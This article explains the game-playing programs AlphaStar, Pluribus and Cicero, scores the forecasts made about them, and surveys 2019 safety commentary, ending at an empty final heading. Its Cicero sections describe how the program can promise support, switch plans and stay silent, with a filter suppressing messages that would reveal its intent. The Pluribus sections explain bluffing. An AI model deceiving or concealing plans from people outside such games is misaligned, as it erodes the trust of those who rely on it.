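# How AI safety researchers reacted to AlphaStar, Pluribus and Cicero

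## The three systems and what they achieved

AlphaStar, Pluribus and Cicero are AI programs that play games against people. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, built AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II. Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built Pluribus to play six-player poker. Meta, formerly Facebook, built Cicero to play the board game Diplomacy. Between January 2019 and November 2022, each reached the level of professionals, or at least of strong human players, in a game where people hide information, bluff or negotiate.

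AI researchers have long used games to measure progress. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. People who work on AI safety (the study of how advanced AI might do serious harm, and how to prevent it) watched the later results from AlphaStar, Pluribus and Cicero to learn how fast the field was moving and whether programs were picking up skills, such as misleading an opponent, that would be dangerous outside a game. However, all three programs are narrow systems, meaning that each was built and trained for one task and cannot transfer its skill to another.

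### Why these games were harder than chess or Go

Chess and Go are games for two players who take turns, see the whole board, and have directly opposed goals. Self-play and search work very well under these conditions. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. In search, the program compares possible moves and replies before each move it makes.

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither side. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to pick each option at random with equal probability. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that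 introduced Cicero, explains that certain self-play algorithms are guaranteed to converge to such a strategy in these games if they get enough computation.

Ordinary search can fail when information is hidden. Brown and Sandholm (2019) show this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, the paper on Pluribus, with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret before the second player does. A chess-style program playing first looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will answer with the equilibrium mix. Every move then has a value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper, and the value of rock would drop to −1. In poker, unlike in chess, the value of a position depends on what the program would have done with the other hands it might hold.

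Simultaneous moves create a similar problem. Diplomacy's seven players can all see the whole board, but they submit their orders at the same time, so each must guess what the others will do.

With more than two players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, where several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players evenly. If each player works out an equilibrium separately and plays their part of it, their combined positions probably won't be an equilibrium.

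Cooperation makes the problem harder still. A program that practises only with copies of itself can settle on habits that work among the copies but confuse other players. Bakhtin and colleagues write that in games that involve cooperation, self-play without human data may fail to produce good play with humans even with infinite computation. An earlier self-play program of theirs was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. It did poorly in games with several humans, even without any talking, because its play did not fit what potential human allies expected.

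### AlphaStar

In the usual tournament form of StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three races, send workers to gather resources, and use those resources for buildings, technology and fighting units. Players can't see most of what their opponent is doing and have to send scouts to find out. They act in real time rather than in turns. A game can last an hour, and a decision in the first minutes may bring a benefit only much later. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's announcement of January 24, 2019, put the number of legal actions at every step at about 10²⁶. No single strategy is best, because each one loses to some other strategy.

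In 2017, AI seemed far from mastering StarCraft II. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals et al., 2017), the paper that opened the game to researchers as a test environment, reported that the baseline agents made no significant progress on the full game.

AlphaStar is a neural network that takes in a list of units and their properties and outputs commands. DeepMind trained it in two stages. First, the network learned to imitate human players from anonymised recordings of their games. After this stage it could beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind then used copies of this network to start a league, in which many versions of the agent played one another and learned from the results. New versions branched off from existing ones, and frozen copies of old versions stayed in the league. The league ran for 14 days, with 16 of Google's specialised chips per agent, and each agent played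 up to 200 years' worth of games.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league because agents trained by plain self-play tend to forget how to beat earlier strategies. An agent that favours rock loses to a successor that favours paper, which loses to one that favours scissors, which loses to rock again, so the agents go in circles without improving. In its second *AlphaStar* post, published on October 30, 2019, DeepMind reported that even training against a mixture of all past strategies did not produce strong StarCraft agents. It therefore gave the agents in the league different jobs. Main agents try to beat everyone, while exploiter agents try only to expose the main agents' flaws so that the main agents learn to fix them.

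DeepMind tested the first version of AlphaStar in December 2018 and announced the results the following month. AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, after another week of training, beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa was one of the strongest professionals in the world. TLO was also a professional, but he was playing Protoss, which was not his usual race. The matches were limited to Protoss against Protoss on one map. AlphaStar also read the game's data directly, so it could take in all visible units at once, while a human has to move a camera around. People soon argued about whether the matches were fair. A prototype that had to use the camera, and had trained for only seven days, lost an exhibition game to MaNa.

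The October version removed most of those restrictions. It played all three races, saw the game through a camera view, and could take at most 22actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. A professional player had approved these limits. It played anonymously on Battle.net, the official server. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it was rated Grandmaster, the game's top league, with each race and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

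That is a very strong result but still short of superhuman, since about one ranked player in 500 remained at or above AlphaStar's level. Much of its strength came from people. Imitation alone produced a player better than 84% of active humans, and DeepMind thought that without prior human knowledge the system would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm, writing between the two announcements, remarked that people had learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota 2 programs (Dota 2 is another competitive video game) once they had more experience against them. They suggested this was because the training methods carried no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

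### Pluribus

Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards over the course of the hand. In each of the four betting rounds, a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that a player can raise by as much as all their chips. The best hand wins the pot, unless all but one player folds, in which case the remaining player wins without showing their cards.

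Unlike AlphaStar, Pluribus learned without any human games. It started by playing at random against copies of itself and improved through a method called counterfactual regret minimization. On each pass, the program simulated a hand with all the players following their current strategies. It then reviewed every decision one player had made and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. The sum of these differences over all passes was an action's "regret", and actions with more regret got a higher probability on the next pass.

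The early passes are nearly random, and their errors continue to affect the result. In the original method, the first pass still has 1/*T* of the total weight after *T* passes. Early in its training, Pluribus weighted pass number *t* by *t*, which reduces the first pass's share to 2/(*T*(*T*+1)). After a thousand passes, that is about one part in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000.

Even so, the full game has far too many situations to treat separately. Pluribus considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at a time and grouped similar hands, so that a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight might count as the same hand. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the blueprint. Pluribus followed it in the first betting round and searched for a more detailed strategy in later rounds. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors problem, the search let every player choose among four ways to continue: the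 blueprint, or the blueprint tilted toward folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy then does badly in the search because some opponent can switch to a style that exploits it.

The other part of the search matters more for what came later because it produces Pluribus's bluffs. A bluff is a move or signal within the rules that is meant to make an opponent misjudge one's position. If a player bets big only with the best possible hand, opponents learn to fold to those bets, and the good hand earns nothing. So before acting, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding and balanced those choices so that its bets revealed little about its cards, which required making some of those bets with weak hands. It then took the action it had chosen for the cards it actually held. Pluribus did not model its opponents' minds or adjust to the people at the table, and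 it played one fixed strategy against everybody.

The main test, published in July 2019, put one copy of Pluribus at a table with five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the compulsory opening bet), which Brown and Sandholm call a very high win rate in this form of poker. In a second test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands.

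Both figures are statistically corrected for luck, but they are still uncertain because poker results vary so much. The standard error on the 48 was 25, so the result is a little under two standard errors above zero (*p* = 0.028 on a one-sided test). The second test gave *p* = 0.014. Together, the results are good evidence that Pluribus beat elite professionals, though the size of its advantage is less certain. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* noted that the win rate did not quite match those of Libratus and DeepStack, two earlier programs for two-player poker.

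Pluribus's low price surprised many readers. The blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 at cloud rates of the time. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors, whereas AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol. Tuomas Sandholm, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, instead stressed the number of opponents, saying that earlier superhuman results in strategic reasoning had all been in contests between two parties. Brown and Sandholm said they did not release the code because people play poker for money.

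### Cicero

Meta describes Diplomacy as a mixture of the board game Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. Seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each army or fleet gets one order per turn: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit's move or defence, or (for fleets) carry an army across water. All orders take effect at the same time. When one lone unit attacks another, their equal strength results in a standoff, so a player usually needs support from other players' units to make progress.

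In full-press Diplomacy, players hold private one-to-one conversations before each main turn. They can discuss anything they like, and their agreements are not binding. The no-press version allows no communication, and programs could already play it well by 2022.

Cicero is a hybrid system made of several parts that were trained separately or written by hand. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes its messages. Meta trained this model first on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games played on the website webDiplomacy. A separate engine plans moves. Whenever the language model writes a message, it receives what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, which consists of the moves that the planning engine currently predicts for Cicero and the player Cicero is addressing.

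To make that link work, the team had to label the old human messages with the moves they were about. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), they trained a model to predict a player's orders from the conversation, after removing the 5% of turns in which the player had most probably lied. They judged a lie more probable when a complaint like "you lied to me last turn" would have been a likely next message. Each message's label is therefore the moves the two players would make if they meant what they had just written.

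In an example turn illustrated in the paper, England asks France whether they should both move into the English Channel and block each other there. France declines because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy.

1. Cicero, as England, predicts what everyone will do. A model trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's own conversations, and Cicero keeps the 35 likeliest sets of orders for each player. France's reply makes a French move to the Mid-Atlantic much more probable.
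2. The planner corrects these guesses for self-interest, on the assumption that players drift toward moves that are good for them, whatever they have said. It then picks the orders for Cicero that do best against the corrected predictions. Here that means sending the London fleet to the North Sea.
3. Those orders become Cicero's half of the intent. For the other half, Cicero looks at the moves that France might plausibly make and takes the one that helps Cicero most.
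4. The language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent, such as "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
5. Filters throw out bad candidates. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and in live games they rejected about 53% of what the model wrote. Another filter drops messages that make the intended moves seem less likely. When the stakes are high enough, a third one scores eight candidates by how the recipient would probably react and discards the worst three.
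6. Cicero sends a surviving message. Every message in or out sends it back to the first step, and when time runs out it plays whatever orders it computed last.

Meta (2022) describes the same procedure in four steps, ending with the filters. The last step in the list above, in which the plan changes during the conversation, matters a good deal.

The correction for self-interest has a simple formula. The planner treats each player *i* as choosing a strategy π to maximise

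*U* = *u*(π) − λ · *D*(π ‖ τ)

where *u* is the expected score, τ is how a human would probably play given the conversation, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π strays from τ. A large λ describes a player who behaves as the talk suggests, and a small one describes a player who just takes the best move. Cicero assumed a range of values for other people, from 0.001 to 0.3 before some scaling. For its own final choice it used 0.003, on a scale where a whole game is worth 1. At that setting, a move that is ten times less likely given the conversation needs to be worth only about 0.007 more in expected score (0.003 times the natural logarithm of 10) for Cicero to prefer it. What it had said to people worked as little more than a tie-breaker.

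The *u* in the formula came from self-play, with a similar penalty that kept the practice games close to human habits. Those games included no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Cicero also evaluated its messages only by their effect on the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how a message might help or hurt a relationship on later turns.

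Two expert players, both co-authors, rated messages from Cicero's dialogue model in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written which. When the model was given an intent, 93% of its messages agreed with the planned moves, compared with 83% when it was given the board state but no intent. In one test, the filters caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent.

Meta announced Cicero's results on November 22, 2022. Between August 19 and October 13, Cicero had played 40 games against 82 people in an online "blitz" league, which allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. The other players did not know they were playing with a program. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over the 40 games. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

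The phrase "more than double" somewhat overstates Cicero's lead. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% leaves the other six players an average of 12.4%. An average player gets 14.3%, and Cicero scored well above that over a reasonable number of games. It ranked 10th of 83 players by average score in the supplement's full table, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game, which is weak evidence of skill. Among the 19 players with at least five games, Cicero came second, behind a human who averaged 35% over 11 games. It can fairly be described as playing like a strong human at a fast time limit.

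### A promise and a stab

The later arguments about Cicero depend on what it means to break a promise in Diplomacy. In an invented example, it is a fall turn, when captured supply centres change hands. France has an army in Picardy and wants Belgium, where a single German army stands. England has a fleet in the English Channel that can reach either Belgium or Brest, a French supply centre that France has left empty.

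France cannot take Belgium alone, since one army against one army is a standoff. England writes, "Go for Belgium, I'll support you." France can attack Belgium with its army or move it back to cover Brest in case England is lying. England must also decide whether to give the support it promised, and neither sees the other's orders until both have submitted them.

| | England supports the attack | England sails for Brest |
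| --- | --- | --- |
| France attacks Belgium | France takes Belgium, two units against one | The attack fails and England takes Brest |
| France covers Brest | Nobody gains anything | Standoff at Brest, nobody gains anything |

If France trusts the promise and England sails for Brest, players call this a stab. Stabs are legal and common, but England loses whatever it could have gained later from France's trust.

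France cannot tell from the board whether England lied about its plans from the start or meant its promise and then took Brest because Germany made a better offer a minute before the deadline. Cicero, playing England, could easily produce the second case. It promises support because its intent at that moment includes the support order. Germany then sends a message, the planner runs again, and Cicero now prefers to take Brest. Nothing in the procedure requires it to tell France. The model that decides whether to send another message does not receive the intents as input, and the value filter is meant to block leaks like a message warning France.

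## Forecasts made before the results, and how they fared

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers, forecasters and bloggers predicted when AI would reach the milestones associated with AlphaStar, Pluribus and Cicero. Their forecasts make it possible to check some of the later claims that these results were a shock or had been expected. Some of the predicted dates were years too late and others look too early, and in several cases the verdict depends on how strictly one reads the question.

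### StarCraft and poker

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them answered questions about when AI would reach various milestones. Each person saw only some of the 32 milestones, so just 37 people answered the poker question and 24 the StarCraft II question. The median forecast for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020. For beating the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, it was six years, or mid-2022.

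Pluribus beat its professional opponents in July 2019, about half a year before the forecast date. It played a long series of hands rather than a tournament, but Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted the milestone as met in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a follow-up to the 2016 survey. They also recalculated the 2016 forecast and got mid-2021, which is two years too late instead of half a year.

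Grace and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same answers but averaged them differently. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define such a curve and drew a single curve from them. For another milestone, outplaying professional testers at every Atari game, the first method gives early 2025 and the second gives late 2033. DeepMind's program Agent57 did it in 2020, before either date. Estimates of how many years the experts were off are therefore only rough.

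The StarCraft forecast is harder to score. AlphaStar beat professionals three and a half years before the forecast date, but it did not meet the milestone as worded. MaNa, one of the two professionals it beat, seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship circuit, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. The later Grandmaster version was level with roughly the top 1,000 players on the European server, not with the very best, so Zhang and colleagues did not count it. The surveyed researchers were far too pessimistic if beating these professionals is enough, but somewhat too optimistic if the milestone is read strictly.

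Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, had one question about an AI beating a StarCraft professional and a stricter one about beating a top-10 player. The first, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, resolved on January 24, 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar. The 258 forecasters' median was August 8, 2019, about six months later, and they gave a 25% chance that this would happen before January 29. The second, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019), opened that November. The forecasters' median was after the question's deadline, which passed four years later without such a defeat.

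In January 2017, Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied how predictable AI progress is, gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He thought existing methods might be enough with more hardware and more researchers, but that a big breakthrough might be needed. The timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* reports that Oriol Vinyals, of DeepMind's StarCraft team, said in March 2018 that he didn't know whether the agent would be able to beat the best humans. AlphaStar won its matches against professionals in December 2018, just before Brundage's deadline, but the public didn't hear about them until after it had passed.

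In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) marked the AlphaStar forecast "too soon to resolve" and noted that it had become a bet. He scored twelve others with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Brundage got 0.22, and all his misses overestimated progress. For example, he gave a 60% chance that a top-three program in the 2017 StarCraft tournament would use deep learning (training large neural networks), but the best such program came fourth. The AlphaStar forecast would barely change his average, because he put it at 50% and it will score 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

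### Diplomacy

The predictions about Diplomacy are less precise. After Cicero's release, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that researchers and forecasters in 2019 had expected full-press play to take until about 2029. If so, their forecast was about seven years too late. But Branwen was describing other people's views after the fact, and he gave no probability.

Other remarks from before the result were similar. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from the day of Meta's announcement, quotes Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who said in February 2021 that the negotiation version of the game would need progress in modelling other players' minds and that "these are early days". A forum commenter who worked on the problem had also expected it to take another few years. Meta called Diplomacy a "near-impossible grand challenge", though a company announcing a success has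 a reason to describe the problem as hard.

Branwen himself had expected faster progress. He supports the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks, more data and more computation are the main source of AI progress. In June 2020, commenting on a new program for no-press Diplomacy, he said that the version with natural language surely could not be much harder, given how language models were improving. His forecast was good, and seems to have been better than the specialists' forecasts. But he gave no date or probability, so nobody can score it, and it would have looked just as good if Cicero had arrived in 2021 or 2024.

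Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted in his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year description of the future, that AI would play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the essay's accuracy but lists this prediction among its few misses, because AI reached that level in late 2022.

That scoring is a little generous to Cicero. It played only blitz games, in which, one commenter pointed out, players are less invested and elaborate schemes are rarer. Kokotajlo had also imagined a different method, in which a giant model trained on text and images would be part of a larger system that learned by trial and error. Meta instead combined several small models. Commenters also noted that the giant models he had expected for 2022 had not appeared by the time Cicero did. He predicted one development three years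 too late and others too early, so his errors do not show a general underestimate of AI.

After Cicero, the forecasts erred in the other direction and were too early. In December 2022, the Metaculus median for superhuman full-press play was May 2024, about a year and a half away. That month passed without a resolution. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022), apparently the same question, later stood at December 4, 2026. By about the end of October 2025, a Metaculus listing showed a median of July 11, 2027, again about a year and a half away.

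| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues, mid-2016 | Poker good enough to win the World Series: 50% by early 2020 (mid-2021 as recalculated by Zhang and colleagues) | Pluribus, July 2019 |
| Grace and colleagues, mid-2016 | Beating the best StarCraft II players at least half the time: 50% by mid-2022 | Not met by AlphaStar |
| Brundage, January 2017 | A StarCraft professional beaten by the end of 2018: 50% | December 2018, announced January 24, 2019 |
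| Metaculus, before the result | "Impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional: median August 8, 2019 | January 24, 2019 |
| Metaculus, from November 2019 | A top-ten StarCraft II player beaten: median after November 30, 2023 | Not by November 30, 2023 |
| Researchers and forecasters in 2019, according to Branwen | Full-press Diplomacy: about 2029, no probability | Cicero, November 2022 |
| Branwen, June 2020 | Full-press not much harder than no-press: no date or probability | Cicero, November 2022 |
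| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Expert-level Diplomacy: 2025, no probability | Cicero, November 2022, in blitz games |
| Metaculus, December 2022 | Superhuman full-press Diplomacy: median May 2024 | Still open in late 2025 |

### What an early success is evidence of

When a result arrives earlier than forecast, AI may be progressing faster than people thought, but the task may also have been easier than it looked, or someone may have unexpectedly decided to fund the work.

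Suppose an observer thinks beforehand that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the game is equally likely to be easy or hard for a computer. The numbers here are invented. Out of 100 well-funded projects in each situation, this many succeed early:

| | Easy game | Hard game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress | 90 | 50 |
| Slow progress | 50 | 10 |

That makes 200 early successes in 400 cases, and progress is fast in 140 of those successes. An observer who sees an early success should therefore raise the probability of fast progress from 50% to 70%. The probability that the game was easy also rises from 50% to 70%. But evidence for one explanation weakens the case for the other. If the observer studies the program and decides that the game was easy, only the first column applies, and the probability of fast progress drops to 64% (90 of 140). If the game was hard, it rises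 to 83% (50 of 60).

If there was only a one in four chance that any well-funded group would try, the observer would have put the chance of early success at 12.5% and been very surprised by the result. Someone who knew that a project was under way would have said 50%. Much of the observer's surprise is that someone funded an attempt, which tells them little about AI.

The same uncertainty makes a missing result hard to interpret. If an observer knows that a well-funded attempt failed, the probability they give to fast progress falls from 50% to 30%. If they see no success but can't tell whether anyone tried, it falls only to about 47%.

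Commenters made versions of all these arguments after Cicero's release, without the numbers. One said that reaching a milestone early is generally evidence both that progress is faster than expected and that the milestone was easier than expected. Another thought Cicero was weak evidence about AI capabilities but took it as a slight sign that full-press Diplomacy was easier than expected, perhaps because expert play needs less backstabbing than people assume.

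A third accepted that the game was easier and found this alarming. On this view, AI had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft, Dota 2 and now Diplomacy without major new techniques, so human abilities in general may be simpler than they seem, and superhuman performance may be closer in every area. This reply deserves to be taken seriously, because if people overrate the difficulty of one task after another, they probably overrate the remaining ones too.

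The commenter's list, however, contains only successes. The 2016 survey offers a fairer test because its milestones were chosen in advance. From the respondents' probabilities, Zhang and colleagues calculated that about 3.9 milestones should have been reached by January 1, 2022. Two were reached: poker and Atari. The gap is within the range of chance (the 95% interval ran from 1 to 7), and Zhang and colleagues suspected that some language milestones were already feasible but that nobody had run the tests. Still, the full list gives no sign that researchers were generally underestimating progress in those years.

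Branwen wrote that, for someone who believed in scaling, the main surprise was that Facebook had funded the work for so long. Diplomacy is a niche game, and nobody had to solve it before 2030, by which time he expected a student or hobbyist to manage it without much effort. He said much the same about DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, and advised anyone making forecasts about the game Settlers of Catan to ask, "will anyone bother?" Meta's work on Cicero was less surprising in this respect, since the company had been working publicly on Diplomacy for over a year.

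Researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 expected AI to beat the best humans at Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down block towers with a catapult, before reaching any other milestone on the list. By 2022, AI still hadn't done so. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because no large company had tried, as most winners of the annual contest were academic groups with little computing power. The contest's organisers think the problem itself is hard for current methods. It is difficult to say who is right without a large attempt on record.

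Careful wording only partly solves this problem. Grace and colleagues asked when a milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. Such a forecast doesn't depend on whether a lab funds the work, but a milestone that nobody has reached may have been feasible for years. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues switched to "achieved and made public", which is easy to check but makes the forecast depend on funding decisions again. Branwen considered a third option, a forecast that applies only if a major lab makes a serious attempt, and rejected it because labs tend not to publish their failures.

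### What follows about risk

None of these forecasts was about harm. A Diplomacy forecast would resolve the same way whether the program won by keeping its word or by lying, and no forecast in the table covers whether a program's skill would carry over to anything outside the game. The dates matter for risk mainly because people have less time to prepare if capabilities arrive years before the field expects them. Brundage thought this made underestimating progress more dangerous than overestimating it, because most of what people would do if they expected fast progress, such as more safety and policy research, is worth doing anyway.

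The games are a limited guide even to timing. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when a researcher expected the milestones and when the same researcher expected human-level AI. The survey took place mostly in September and October 2019, after Pluribus and AlphaStar's first matches. Researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey, even though the 2019 definition was easier to satisfy. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 2%, down from 5%. Many other things happened in those three years, and the two surveys mostly reached different people, but the answers give no sign that machine learning researchers as a group saw the two game results as warning signs.

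Before the result, one commenter on Cicero had thought that full-press Diplomacy was significantly harder than the version without negotiation, because of the politics. The result made them doubt this, but their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe stayed about the same.

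## Reactions to AlphaStar and Pluribus in 2019

People who followed AI safety wrote a good deal about AlphaStar in 2019. They argued mostly about whether it had won by out-thinking its opponents, which would be evidence about AI progress in general, or by clicking faster and more accurately than any person, which simple game programs could already do. They wrote much less about whether a program like AlphaStar could do harm.

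### Computation and reliability

After DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first matches in January, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, estimated that the training had taken 28,000 petaflop-days of computation (a petaflop-day is one day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). DeepMind had used 16 chips per agent, each capable of 420 trillion operations per second, and a graph seemed to show about 600 agents in the league by the end. That comes to about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the commenter assumed an average of half that over 14 days. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had trained about 13 months earlier, had taken 1,800 petaflop-days by OpenAI's estimate. The increase is about sixteenfold, or four doublings in 13 months. The commenter concluded that the largest experiments were still doubling their computation every three and a half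 months, as OpenAI had found in 2018.

The estimate was probably far too high, because it assumes that every agent kept training until the end. Another commenter later argued that the older agents had stopped training and served only as fixed opponents. If only one agent was training at any moment, the total would be about 94 petaflop-days, or 300 times less. Forecasters later used a figure of 10²³ operations for AlphaStar, or about 1,160 petaflop-days. That is less than AlphaGo Zero's total, so on this figure AlphaStar doesn't support the trend. These estimates also leave out the ordinary processors that ran the game.

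DeepMind (2019) also suggested in its announcement that the league could help make AI safer. Professionals had often beaten StarCraft programs by finding odd ways to provoke mistakes, and DeepMind wrote that league training finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". It hoped similar methods would be useful in safety-critical fields like energy.

A LessWrong commenter doubted that AlphaStar's league had much to do with the problems AI safety researchers worry about. In the league, "going wrong" means losing the game. The training finds the agents that are hardest to beat among those it has produced, but it relies on someone having already specified the right goal. That is easy in StarCraft. Oriol Vinyals said that most agents got a reward of 1 for a win, and that an agent meant to favour a unit called the disruptor got 2 for a win in which it had built at least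 one. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule for "act in people's interests". The commenter also saw no obvious link to whether a system stays safe as it becomes more capable.

The league is somewhat relevant to the narrower problem of finding a system's failures before someone else does. In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, part of his regular digest of AI safety research, Shah (2019) discussed a proposal to train one system to look for inputs that make another fail. He thought it would be very hard to know that the search had found every failure, and a single missed one could be enough for a catastrophe. His objection also applies to the league, though he wasn't writing about it there. In the January exhibition match, MaNa found a way to harass AlphaStar that it handled badly, and won by repeating it.

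### Speed, accuracy and the camera

After consulting TLO, DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act. The program could take no more than 50 actions in 5 seconds, 100 in 15 seconds, 160 in 30 seconds and 300 in a minute. StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), and the five-second limit was equivalent to 600 APM. A graph in DeepMind's announcement showed AlphaStar averaging 277 APM, less than either professional.

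Many viewers found the graph misleading. Professionals press a lot of keys that do nothing useful, sometimes to keep their fingers warm, and AlphaStar had won its battles in short bursts that no person could match. One LessWrong commenter called the graph unethical and a bad sign for AI governance, arguing that some people at DeepMind must have known the game well enough to see the problem. Another thought it was an honest mistake, because DeepMind had been open about AlphaStar's other advantages. On January 29, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note to the graph explaining that TLO's key settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.

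In 2019, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, tried to settle the matter with data. He measured the busiest five-second stretches in each of AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa and each of 15 replays of matches between professionals. He then watched the replays to see whether the players were fighting at those moments.

| Actions per minute | Human professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
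| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the second game | 270 (MaNa) | 180 |
| Highest five seconds of the second game | 615 (MaNa) | 495 |
| Usual peaks in combat | 200–350 | Above 400 on 14 occasions, above 500 on six |
| Lowest combat peak in a win | 215 | Just under 500 |

AlphaStar looks slower than MaNa in the first two rows, but MaNa reached his peak early in the game by flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when it moved units individually, picked out MaNa's weakest ones and lifted others off the ground, all without a misplaced click. Korzekwa tested the effect of useless actions on his own play. In a match against the built-in opponent, he added as many as he could outside combat, which raised his APM from 50 to 130, and he played about as well as before.

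Human professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, partly by holding down a key to repeat an order. In combat, Korzekwa couldn't find a clear case of anyone exceeding 400 to 450 APM after excluding idle clicks and orders to buildings. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially affect the result, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

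His method had weaknesses. He judged by eye what counted as combat, he isn't an expert player, and his software could misplace events by a few seconds. But he chose replays of professionals whom players had named as exceptionally fast, which should have narrowed the gap between people and AlphaStar.

The effect of the camera was harder to measure. AlphaStar didn't have to move a camera in its ten wins, so it spent no actions on looking around and could easily fight in several places at once. The prototype that had to move one lost to MaNa, but it had only half the training of the agents that beat him. In DeepMind's league, agents with that little training lost 94% of their games against the fully trained ones. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training both contributed to the defeat. He couldn't rule out that all the agents had the flaw MaNa exploited, and that MaNa just needed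 until the sixth game to find it.

AlphaStar also had an advantage unrelated to speed. After losing his first game, a professional prepared a counter to the strategy he had just seen, but then faced a completely different one. A reader of Shah's newsletter explained that DeepMind had entered five different agents for one game each, which the player did not know. He therefore could not learn his opponent's habits as he could have in a five-game match against a human.

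However, speed alone was not enough to win. An organiser of a league for StarCraft programs wrote that some programs reached 70,000 APM and still lost to opponents that made better decisions. No earlier program had come close to beating a professional. Shah thought people were paying too much attention to whether AlphaStar was superhuman. He considered "top human performance" an arbitrary line and thought the interesting fact was that AlphaStar was anywhere near it.

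Some commenters also disagreed that a win through speed was reassuring. One wrote that weak strategy combined with perfect execution could still be dangerous, and imagined a future AI attacking people in the street while observers explain that it isn't really intelligent, just very good with guns. This is a fair point in general, but AlphaStar's perfect execution depended on the game supplying an exact list of units and their health, which it would not get elsewhere. The same commenter worried that a company might present a safety test of a more advanced system as misleadingly as DeepMind had presented its speed graph.

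### What changed by October

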